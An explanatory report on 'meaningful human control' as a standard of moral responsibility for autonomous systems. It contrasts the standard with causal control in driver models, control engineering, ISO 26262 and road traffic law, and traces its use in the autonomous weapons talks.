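# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems: a standard of moral responsibility, compared with control in engineering and traffic psychology

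## What control and responsibility mean here

Meaningful human control is a moral standard for machines that act partly or wholly on their own. It is met when the relation between such a machine and the people who build, use and regulate it leaves people morally responsible for what the machine does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and engineers later applied it to cars, where "control" already had a more physical sense.

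A woman sits behind the wheel of a car that keeps its lane and its distance by itself. On a country road, the car drifts onto the shoulder and hits a man changing a tyre, breaking his leg. The software was steering, but the woman could have steered back or braked, and the car would have responded. Engineers and traffic psychologists use "control" to mean roughly this power to change a machine's behaviour through one's own inputs. An input can be a push on the brake or, higher up in the psychologist John Michon's three levels of driving, a choice of manoeuvre or route. This report calls this power causal control.

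Who is responsible for the broken leg is a separate question, because a person can have causal control without being responsible, or be responsible without having causal control. The answer depends on facts that the story has so far left out. If the woman was reading messages although she knew that the system needed watching, she bears much of the blame, and never having touched the wheel is a poor excuse. If she was watching, and the car lurched sideways half a second before it struck the man, it would be unfair to blame her, even though she had the same wheel and pedals. If the maker's engineers knew that the software loses the road edge where fresh asphalt meets gravel, and the company sold the car anyway, they are responsible, or share responsibility, though none of them could have moved the wheel that afternoon.

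### The responsibility gap

In a further version of the story nobody looks blameworthy. The woman was attentive, the engineers tested with care, and the software, which had learned to steer from many examples, did something that no one had reason to expect. Andreas Matthias named this situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that machines that learn undermine the traditional view that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, because makers and operators are in principle unable to predict how such machines will behave. It is unfair to hold people responsible or liable for behaviour they cannot predict. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot resolve.

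The summary of Matthias in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* instead emphasizes intervention: the less people can directly control or interrupt a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. In a car, the driver can intervene at any moment but has little idea what the software will do next, while the engineer has a much better idea but cannot intervene. The argument is strongest when no one involved can predict the machine's behavior or intervene.

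The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the one from "could not predict this" to "cannot be responsible for this". A maker who cannot predict which car will drift, or where, may still know that a few in every million will, and people who knowingly sell a risky product are usually held responsible for the harm it causes. The law also often imposes liability without fault, so Matthias's conclusion is less secure for liability than for blame. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

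In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci keep the idea of a responsibility gap but argue that it is a set of several problems. They use older philosophical, legal and sociological theories of responsibility to separate four of them. They also move the focus away from "autonomous systems", partly because machine autonomy is so disputed. That suits cars, since many of today's systems that steer and brake still need an attentive driver.

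- **Culpability gap.** Someone suffers harm and nobody deserves the blame. This is the gap that worried Matthias, and the attentive driver, the careful engineers and the unexpected swerve are an example of it.
- **Moral accountability gap.** People can no longer explain their conduct to one another. The injured man asks the woman why she drove onto the shoulder, and she can only reply that the car did it. An engineer with the log can tell him what the software computed but not why it took the shoulder for road. He may want that answer even if he wants nobody punished.
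- **Public accountability gap.** Officials cannot account to citizens for a decision. A city licenses driverless shuttles on the strength of software tests that its staff do not understand. After an injury near a school, residents ask why the shuttles were running there, and the licensing office has no reasons to give.
- **Active responsibility gap.** People fail to see, or to take up, a duty to prevent harm. An engineer assumes that dealers tell buyers about the system's trouble with parked vehicles. The dealer assumes that the manual does it, and the buyer never opens the manual. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the gap is already there.

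A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. A better event log helps the man who wants an explanation, but the dealer still says nothing. Fining the driver would give the public someone to blame, but the residents would still learn nothing about the licence. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the concept differently, into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". Under the second term, a fault in control is a problem whether or not anyone can be found to take the blame.

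### What the person must do at each level of automation

A driver's responsibility to others depends on what the automation leaves for her to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Automation level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Either steers or manages speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
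| 2 | Steers and manages speed together | Watch the road throughout and correct the system without waiting for a prompt |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks; no need to watch the road |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a person could drive | Nothing while the system drives |

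The "set conditions" are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the system's makers designed it, known as its operational design domain. One system might work only on motorways, in dry weather and slow traffic. A level therefore describes a system in use rather than a whole car. In a dual-mode vehicle, which a person can drive by hand or leave to its automation, the level can change several times on one trip, and the person's duties change with it.

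Those duties change most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the woman in the example may not move her hands for an hour, but she is still the driver. She must watch the road and notice when the software goes wrong, since it may not alert her. At level 3, the system monitors the road, and she must respond when it prompts her. If she is holding a phone, she is neglecting her task at level 2, but at level 3 the system may permit it. Her causal control barely changes between the levels because the physical arrangement is almost the same, but what other people can reasonably expect of her changes a great deal.

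SAE presents its levels of driving automation as a technical description, and they do not settle who is to blame for a crash. If a level 3 system prompts the driver to take over two seconds before an impact, she is the last person to touch the wheel but has too little time to do anything useful.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, brought "meaningful human control" into public debate in 2013 because of people in a similar position. It argued that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not provide adequate control. It used the word "meaningful" to rule out the second case.

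Critics complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" had no definition. It ruled out an operator who presses a button in ignorance, but it set no standard for how much an operator must know, about which targets, or how long before the strike. Governments that wanted different weapons could all endorse it. The 2018 philosophical account tried to define it with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns the human reasons that a system responds to, and tracing concerns the people who understand the system well enough to answer for it.

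Diplomats have worked on the same difficulty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025) shows that delegates were still arguing about what the phrase meant. By September 2026, the programme published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), listed a side event on "the Retreat from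 'Meaningful'".

At that last session the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and the delegates treated the change as significant. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript rather than an official record, Israel welcomed the new order because the old phrase, taken as one concept, suggests continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that the law may require. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for "human" to apply to both terms.

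The dispute over word order reflected a disagreement about what people are supposed to control. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect for as long as the weapon operates. Its delegate said that no one could intervene meaningfully when a weapon is defending against missiles that arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. This position avoids Singapore's objection because people can exercise much of that control before launch. The draft that Human Rights Watch defended included limits on the time, place, scale and targets of an operation, which serve roughly the same purpose for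 a weapon as an operational design domain does for a car. Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the preparatory meeting of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) that the report contains a requirement of "control and human judgment". Those words left much open to interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing day, Türkiye said that they set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its own forms of it, which is close to what critics of the original phrase had feared.

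The report also lost material relevant to Matthias's problem. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final version drops references to design and development, and to predictability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch pointed to a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement keeps part of the idea, but without the references to design, it is less clear what the makers are responsible for.

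The review conference ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. At the end of 2026, states have accepted wording on human control by consensus, but they have not adopted a treaty and do not agree on what the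 wording requires.

Campaigners have kept the older phrase for a reason that also applies to cars. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. If so, three questions must be settled before anyone can say who is responsible for the man's broken leg: what the standard requires of the people and of the machine, how it differs from causal control, which the woman behind the wheel had throughout, and whether it can still be met when no one is behind the wheel.

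## Michon's model of the driver and control in engineering

Michon first divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational tasks in a 1971 lecture at the University of Groningen, and he developed the model in a 1985 paper, *A Critical View of Driver Behavior Models*. Traffic psychologists still use the model, and its vocabulary now appears in engineering standards and treaty law.

### A drive to Amsterdam

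Choices about a trip, such as the route and the time of arrival, belong to the strategic level of Michon's model. Michon gave the example of a trip to a conference in Amsterdam to explain how Soar, a computer program that models human problem solving, might plan a drive. His paper appeared in Haight, Hauer and colleagues (1988), *Contributions of the Invited Speakers*. The traveller first chooses between driving and public transport. If she drives, she has to reach the motorway and then choose the A28 or the A50, whichever makes the better trip.

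Suppose she takes the A28, wants to arrive by ten and plans to drive at 100 km/h. Near Zwolle she comes up behind a lorry doing 80 and decides to overtake, which is a tactical choice, like keeping a distance or changing lanes. To overtake, she checks a mirror, presses the accelerator and makes small steering corrections, all at the operational level. In the 1985 paper, Michon gave each level a time scale: milliseconds for the operational, seconds for the tactical and "long" for the strategic.

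The higher levels constrain the lower ones. The lorry is in the driver's way only because she wants to do 100 to make her appointment at ten. If she had the whole day free, she might have stayed behind it and used the pedals and steering wheel differently. Schaap (2012) explains in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations* that a choice at one level also determines which information matters at the level below. Once the driver has decided to overtake, the gap in the left lane matters more than the sign for the next service station.

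Sometimes events at a lower level change the driver's higher-level goals. If the car starts to slide on a wet patch, the driver has to correct it at once, whatever her route or preferred speed. Afterwards she may drive at 70 and accept that she will be late. Michon allowed for this in 1985, writing that "goals may occasionally be adapted to fit the outcome of certain maneuvers". Schaap points out that few researchers had tested this upward influence in real driving, and that some doubt whether there is a distinct switch, since drivers revise their goals continuously.

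Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, object to another part of Michon's model. Michon wanted a theory in which control could "switch from one level to the other" at the right moments, and they take this to mean that control operates on only one level at a time. But drivers keep their lane, overtake and think about the fuel gauge all at once, so they describe driving as four loops that run simultaneously. The fastest loop holds speed and lane position, and takes less than a second and hardly any attention. The next takes between a second and a minute. The third, watching the car and the traffic, can last the whole journey. The fourth, choosing the destination, takes a few minutes, mostly before departure.

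The objection may be unfair to Michon. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, reads him as describing processes that typically work together, and Michon's 1988 paper describes a driver who looks for her exit, meanwhile overtakes a car, and then resumes looking. He used the example against older theories that treated behaviour as a chain of responses to stimuli and so could not explain how a person does one task in the middle of another.

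Michon's levels describe the task of driving without specifying what performs it. He called them a convenient way to divide the field into manageable parts. When two colleagues built a model of the driver's mind with a processing unit for each level, he compared this to assuming that every step in a recipe corresponds to a distinct feature of the finished dish.

### The cruise controller

On a quiet stretch the driver switches on the cruise control, which takes over the part of the operational level that concerns speed. It works by feedback: the controller compares the speed the car should have with the speed it does have, and pushes in the direction that shrinks the difference. The simplest rule is

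$$u = K(r - y),$$

where *r* is the set speed, *y* is the measured speed, *K* is a constant that the engineers choose, and *u* is the corrective force, on top of whatever force holds the car at the set speed on a level road. With *r* = 100 km/h, *y* = 96 km/h and *K* = 50 newtons per km/h, the controller adds 50 × 4 = 200 newtons. At 99 km/h it adds 50 newtons, and at 102 km/h the result is negative, so that the car slows down.

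Under this rule, a car that needs an extra 200 newtons to hold its speed on a long hill settles at 96 km/h, because at 100 the correction would be zero. Doubling *K* halves the shortfall, to 2 km/h. But an engine responds with a delay, so a very large *K* makes the controller apply large corrections based on an outdated speed, and the car surges and falls back. Engineers usually add a second term that grows for as long as an error persists. They judge the result by how large the error gets, how quickly it disappears and whether the speed oscillates.

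The equation has no term for who chose *r* or what that person understood, such as whether they knew there was ice beyond the next bend. An engineer doesn't need such a term to make the car hold its speed. The controller supplies 200 newtons whether the driver set 100 on purpose, she pressed "resume" and brought back her husband's setting from the day before, or a child reached over and pressed the button.

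Michon similarly worried that people who describe simple feedback mechanisms as having goals credit the model with much more explanatory power than it has shown. By simple feedback he meant a mechanism that keeps some quantity constant without changing its own structure. The cruise controller, for example, only compares one number with another, so saying that it "wants" to do 100 treats it as having a goal when it has none.

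Engineers have modelled human drivers in the same way. Michon and Kuiken (1992) write in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support* that feedback models from the 1960s predict fairly precisely how people keep their lane and follow another car, at least under ideal conditions. These models fit emergencies less well. In *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving*, Markkula (2014) contrasts models of routine driving, in which the driver corrects errors after about 0.2 seconds, with the one or two seconds that people need to react when a crash is near. At 100 km/h, a car covers less than 6 metres in 0.2 seconds and 28 to 56 metres in one to two seconds. A designer who assumed the shorter delay in emergencies would rely on drivers to prevent crashes that they could not react to in time.

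### Supervisory control

With the cruise control on, the driver's job changes to what Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called supervisory control. The person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives reports from it, while the computer runs the feedback loop by itself. Sheridan developed the idea in the 1970s for undersea robots, whose operators could not steer every movement from the surface.

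Sheridan listed five things a supervisor does: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn from the result. The driver on the A28 does all five on a small scale. She decides that 100 is a sensible speed, presses the button and watches the traffic. She brakes when a van cuts in, and by Zwolle she has learned that the system is slow on hills.

The theory helps designers divide work between people and computers, including how often someone has to look at a display and how many machines one person can look after. It deals mostly with quantities of time and attention. *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving* applies it to steering using "time-to-line-crossing", the time left before the car reaches the edge of its lane if the driver holds the wheel still. A car that is 0.9 metres from the line and drifts towards it at 0.3 metres per second has a time-to-line-crossing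 of 3 seconds. The paper also uses a second model, in which the driver becomes less certain of the car's position while she is not looking. The researchers tested both models by blocking drivers' view for short periods at different speeds.

Unlike the feedback equation, Sheridan's scheme includes the person who chooses *r* and specifies what that person has to do for the system to work. A man who falls asleep while using cruise control is a bad supervisor. The theory can be used to predict roughly when his car will leave the road, but whether he deserves blame depends on facts outside the theory, such as whether he knew he was tired.

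### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, deals with harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each fault, such as a steering motor that suddenly pulls to the left at motorway speed, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. The standard calls this last factor controllability. In class C1 at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90% can, and in C3 fewer than 90% can.

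Together the ratings determine how rigorously the part must be developed, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill and that matters in everyday driving, C3 leads to D, the strictest grade, and C1 leads to B. A maker who believes that nearly every driver would cope may therefore build the steering motor to less demanding rules.

The evidence for that belief can be thin. Under an annex to the standard, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope is suitable support for a C2 rating. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, a group of 20 would all cope about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04). A test with no failures therefore makes it unlikely that the true share is below 85%, but doesn't establish that it reaches 90%. Engineers applying the standard are also meant to assume a driver who has a licence, is not tired and obeys the law.

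Controllability is an estimate about a population of drivers. If 92 drivers in 100 can hold the car straight, the fault is rated C2, and the other 8 leave the road although they may have done nothing wrong. The rating therefore cannot prove that the driver in a particular crash could have saved the situation, although a lawyer for the maker might cite it as proof. It also does not apply to the software in the earlier example, which loses the road edge where asphalt meets gravel, because nothing in that car is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations.

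### The driver's duty in the road traffic conventions

Under the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, control is a duty that a driver owes to others. Both treaties require every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. The Vienna text adds that the driver must be "in a position to perform all manoeuvres required of him" and able to exercise due and proper care. Both treaties exist to make road rules uniform enough for people to drive safely across borders. Neither includes a scale for measuring control. A court or a police officer has to decide whether a driver met the duty, usually under the national law that puts it into effect.

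The duty presupposes that the driver has causal control and requires her to keep it. If her brakes fail without warning, she loses the power to stop, and a court may well find that she did nothing wrong. But a driver who climbs into the back seat while the car is moving commits an offence by giving up that power.

Automation made the wording hard to apply, and the parties to the Vienna Convention amended it twice. Since 2016, a driver-assistance system has satisfied the duty of control if it meets international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to satisfy the requirement that a vehicle have a driver, if it complies with the technical rules and the traffic law of the country where it operates. The second amendment defines such a system as one that exercises "dynamic control", meaning all the "operational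 and tactical functions" needed to move the vehicle in real time. Under this definition, software performs the functions at two of Michon's three levels.

### Does causal control demand too little?

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio have turned Michon's levels into a general definition of control. In their paraphrase, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. This definition is more theirs than Michon's, since he was describing the tasks that make up driving. They admit that it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control.

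Software can therefore be a controller. If the car moves left whenever the program commands it, the program has operational control in the same sense as the woman on the A28 does when she turns the wheel.

Michon had himself considered automated driving. In 1987 he proposed developing the intelligence for a robot that could pass a driving test by 2000. In 1992 he and Kuiken listed nine ways in which electronics could support a driver, ranging from making things easier to see, through warnings and advice, to "autonomous or primary control (robot driving)". Their own prototype would generally not intervene or take control, but Michon later presented it in *Traffic and Safety* as a forerunner of "smart cars".

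Hollnagel and his co-authors go further and treat the driver and the car as one joint system. The system is in control of a situation if nothing unexpected happens or if it can still avoid the unwanted outcome. Suppose the driver has dozed off and the automatic emergency brake stops the car a metre short of a queue. By this definition, the joint system was in control. That is the right result for an engineer deciding whether to fit the brake, though nobody would praise the driver for avoiding the crash.

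The other consequence is that, on the paraphrase, a passenger can have some control of a driverless car. If she gets in, says "Central Station" and closes her eyes, and the car takes her there, it is responding to her plan, which gives her control at the strategic level. She keeps that control even if the car runs a red light on the way, because it is still taking her to the station. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that an agent loses control only when the vehicle no longer responds at any level.

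Much of this depends on the word "or". Michon's driver has to plan, manoeuvre and steer, so a person who only plans does one part of the task. Hollnagel and his co-authors state that effective control requires control on all levels at the same time. If we replace "or" with "and", the passenger no longer controls the car, although she still decides where it goes. Heikoop et al. similarly hold that meaningful human control, the moral standard, should cover all three of Michon's levels. The change does not remove the other consequence, however, because a program that plans the route, picks the lane and turns the wheel still has control on every level.

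Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that the notion is not demanding enough, for two reasons. It may lead people to think that a human is in control when she controls the system only very loosely, which is dangerous. It also does not distinguish between human and artificial controllers, although only humans can bear responsibility, so it may leave a gap in responsibility after an accident.

The point about responsibility is not a good criticism of the models, because someone who wants to know whether a car will stay in its lane doesn't need to know whether its controller is the kind of thing one can blame. Traffic researchers had practical reasons to leave blame out. Frank Haight, who spoke at the same 1988 conference as Michon, argued that "fault" is a legal concept which helps police officers and lawyers but gives little guidance to anyone trying to prevent accidents. In his paper in Haight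 and colleagues, he complained that once researchers sort crashes by fault, they assign nearly all of it to the road user and stop looking for other causes. At the same conference, Hale, Stoop and colleagues (1988), in *Theoretical Analysis and Models*, explained a driver's error in a way that would help road designers, using Michon's theory of the rules that drivers follow.

The point about safety is more relevant, since these researchers cared about safety. By the standards of traffic psychology itself, a designer would be wrong to conclude that a human is in control because a passenger can name a destination. But Michon's model has no single category for "human in control". Under the model, the passenger has the strategic task and something else has to do the tactical and operational ones, which is what the designer needs to know.

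So the criticism is mainly of people who use the models to infer that a driver is answerable for what the car did because it responded to her. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio come close to saying this. They recommend Michon's scheme for describing how drivers and automation share the work, but they think problems arise when people rely on it to settle who is in control of an automated car.

That use already occurs in practice, though. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer's estimate of what drivers can do raises or lowers its own obligations before anyone has been hurt. Under the Vienna Convention, causal control is part of a legal duty. The 2016 amendment allows a system because the driver can override it, without requiring that she would notice in time that she needs to. The 2022 amendment lets software satisfy the requirement for a driver and leaves it to each country's law to determine which person,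 if any, takes over the driver's duties.

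## The 2018 account of meaningful human control

A driver can have all the causal control that engineers measure and still not deserve blame for a crash. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) used an older debate about what makes people responsible for their own actions to work out what else responsibility requires. They wanted conditions that engineers could design for, because moral objections have little effect once a machine is in use.

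Like Article 36, the 2018 account holds that pressing a button when prompted is not enough for meaningful human control. It describes two other ways in which someone "in the loop" can lack that control. She may be able to influence the machine but not the part of the process that leads to the harm, or she may intentionally affect the outcome without understanding what the machine can do. A state could still declare her responsible, but criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so the charge would be unfair and might also fail in court.

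### Responsibility without freedom from causes

Genes, upbringing and a bad night's sleep help explain what people do. Incompatibilists believe nobody is responsible for an action that such causes fully explain. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, think people have a special power to escape these causes. Others, the free will sceptics, think nobody has this power and nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists believe a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation, provided the causes work through her in the right way.

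Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without defending it. They set aside scepticism about moral responsibility because, if nobody is ever responsible, machines cannot make things worse. They also set aside libertarianism, because a machine lacks the special power that libertarians think responsibility requires, so handing it a decision would seem to end human responsibility for that decision. This second dismissal is too quick, because a libertarian can answer that a commander used her special power when she launched the weapon and is responsible for what followed. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves quote Manuel Vargas's observation that nearly every side in the free will debate relies on it. Their account may therefore depend on compatibilism less than they suggest.

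They take their description of "the right way" from compatibilism. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought it was enough that an action came from the person's own desires rather than from force. Modern compatibilists think this is too little, because a man with a severe compulsion to wash his hands also acts on his own desire. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call what he lacks guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. The mechanism is the process behind the action, such as careful thought, habit or a phobia.

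Fischer and Ravizza's theory excuses an agoraphobic who fails to help someone in the street who could be rescued without serious risk. He knows that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors even when he has a strong reason to leave. The theory judges his responsibility by how the mechanism behind his behaviour would respond if his reasons were different, whether or not he has the power to change those reasons.

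It is harder to say how responsive the mechanism must be. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the theory, the mechanism has to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only lead the person to act on them in some. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic who would leave his house if it were on fire. He responds to one reason, but few people would blame him for staying in on other days. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of a "sufficiently broad range of circumstances", which seems to excuse him, but they do not say how broad the range must be.

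Manipulation shows why the mechanism must also be the person's own. Suppose someone has secretly conditioned a woman to distrust her business partner. She still weighs evidence and changes her plans when the facts change, so her mechanism responds to reasons, but the reasons are largely the manipulator's. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person owns a mechanism only if she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects, and has good evidence for both beliefs.

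### From one person's mind to a sociotechnical system

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about what happens inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the two conditions apply to the software, its operators and their screens together. They cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory, and counted the notebook as part of his mind.

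Otto wrote the entries in his notebook, carries it everywhere and trusts it without question. A commander using a targeting computer did not write its software, shares it with many other people and would be reckless to trust it so readily. If the argument depended on the computer being part of her mind, it would probably fail.

The account may need only the weaker claim that people can act through things that are not part of their minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it for the result. The example supports the step from minds to tools, but it also raises a problem for the account. A coin does not respond to reasons, yet the woman is responsible because she knowingly left the matter to chance. If that is enough for responsibility, it is unclear why the tool must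 respond to reasons too.

Perhaps they wanted more than someone to hold responsible. They also asked what control people need to avoid unreasonable risks. A weapon that behaved as randomly as a coin toss would be intolerable even if a general accepted all the blame.

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person who understands the mechanism is also the person whose action it produces. Extending the theory to a sociotechnical system also separates these roles, since the machine might respond to the reasons of a legislature while only an engineer understands it. Fischer and Ravizza give no argument that this would make anyone responsible. The extension is best read as a proposal and judged by how well it handles cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to agree, since they call guidance control a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility".

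### Tracking

Tracking, the first condition of meaningful human control, restates responsiveness to reasons using an idea about knowledge from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this idea with a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. A viewer goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final between the same two men, which Federer won. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match in the replay, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes, and he wins. Her belief is true and reasonable, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

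According to Nozick, a person knows that something is the case only if it is true, she believes it, and her belief meets two further conditions:

- If it were not the case, she would not believe it.
- If it were the case, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the condition about what she would believe if Federer had lost. The word "were" in Nozick's conditionals signals that they concern what would happen if the facts were different. In elementary logic, by contrast, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Since Federer won, "if Federer lost, then she believes that he lost" is trivially true on that reading, however badly the broadcast misled her.

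Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then replace the viewer with a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks the children if it would report them when, and only when, they are there. But the system must also respond to people's reasons. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives, the commander might have a reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

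A system satisfies the tracking condition if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software lie between the person and the effect. Its responsiveness must also be demonstrable and verifiable, so a weapon that behaved well but could not be tested would not qualify. The machine does not have to understand morality. For example, a car that reliably brakes for pedestrians responds to a reason for braking, even though it has no concept of a reason.

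Good results can hide a failure of tracking. In 2016, for example, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program learned to detect snow, because the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. The researchers had chosen these pictures deliberately, to find out whether people would notice what the program had learned.

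The program correctly labels a wolf in snow and a husky on grass, so it scores well as long as new pictures follow the same pattern. But it would label a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf on grass "husky". To track wolves, it would have to identify the animal correctly across a wide variety of backgrounds. Suppose 98 of a tester's 100 pictures follow the usual pattern. The program scores 98%, but the same program would score 2% on pictures of the same animals with the backgrounds swapped.

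The same could be true of the car in the earlier example, which drifted onto the shoulder where fresh asphalt met gravel. If the software follows the contrast between dark and pale surfaces, it will keep the lane for thousands of kilometres on roads with pale verges. But it responds to brightness, which has nothing to do with the driver's reason for staying on the road. More test driving on similar roads would raise the engineers' confidence without revealing the fault.

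Whether a device tracks something can also depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank contains. A crew that knows this will see a reading of 1,100 litres and correctly conclude that the tank holds 1,000, but a new crew that hasn't been told about the error will overestimate the fuel every time.

No real system responds correctly in every possible situation, and programs that work with probabilities certainly do not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They give no method for setting it, but they point out that engineers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

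### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk at that moment to respond to reasons. People still blame him, because he was sober when he started to drink and knew that he would be driving. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If someone had slipped a drug into his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

In the free will debate, tracing usually links a person's action to their own earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to many people and to machines, using the example of an airliner's collision avoidance system. When two aircraft come dangerously close, the pilot should normally do what the system requires, though he can override it. He may have no time to judge whether it is right, but before relying on it he could have checked, or asked others to check, whether it would let him do what he ought to do. If he neglected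 this, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent.

The pilot cannot check everything, so he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did poor work, the pilot may be blameless, and responsibility traces back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have their own duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

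The tracing condition requires at least one person, among all those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably praise or blame her for those effects, given her role.

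The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly where a weapon fails but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the programmers and commanders have all the necessary understanding, and nobody means any harm, but there is arguably still a responsibility gap.

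The requirement makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm. The programmers know that something needs fixing, and the commanders know that it would be their job to fix it, but only someone who knew both would be likely to act. The requirement is also demanding, because large systems are the work of hundreds of people, and perhaps no single person understands everything such a system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how complete that person's understanding has to be.

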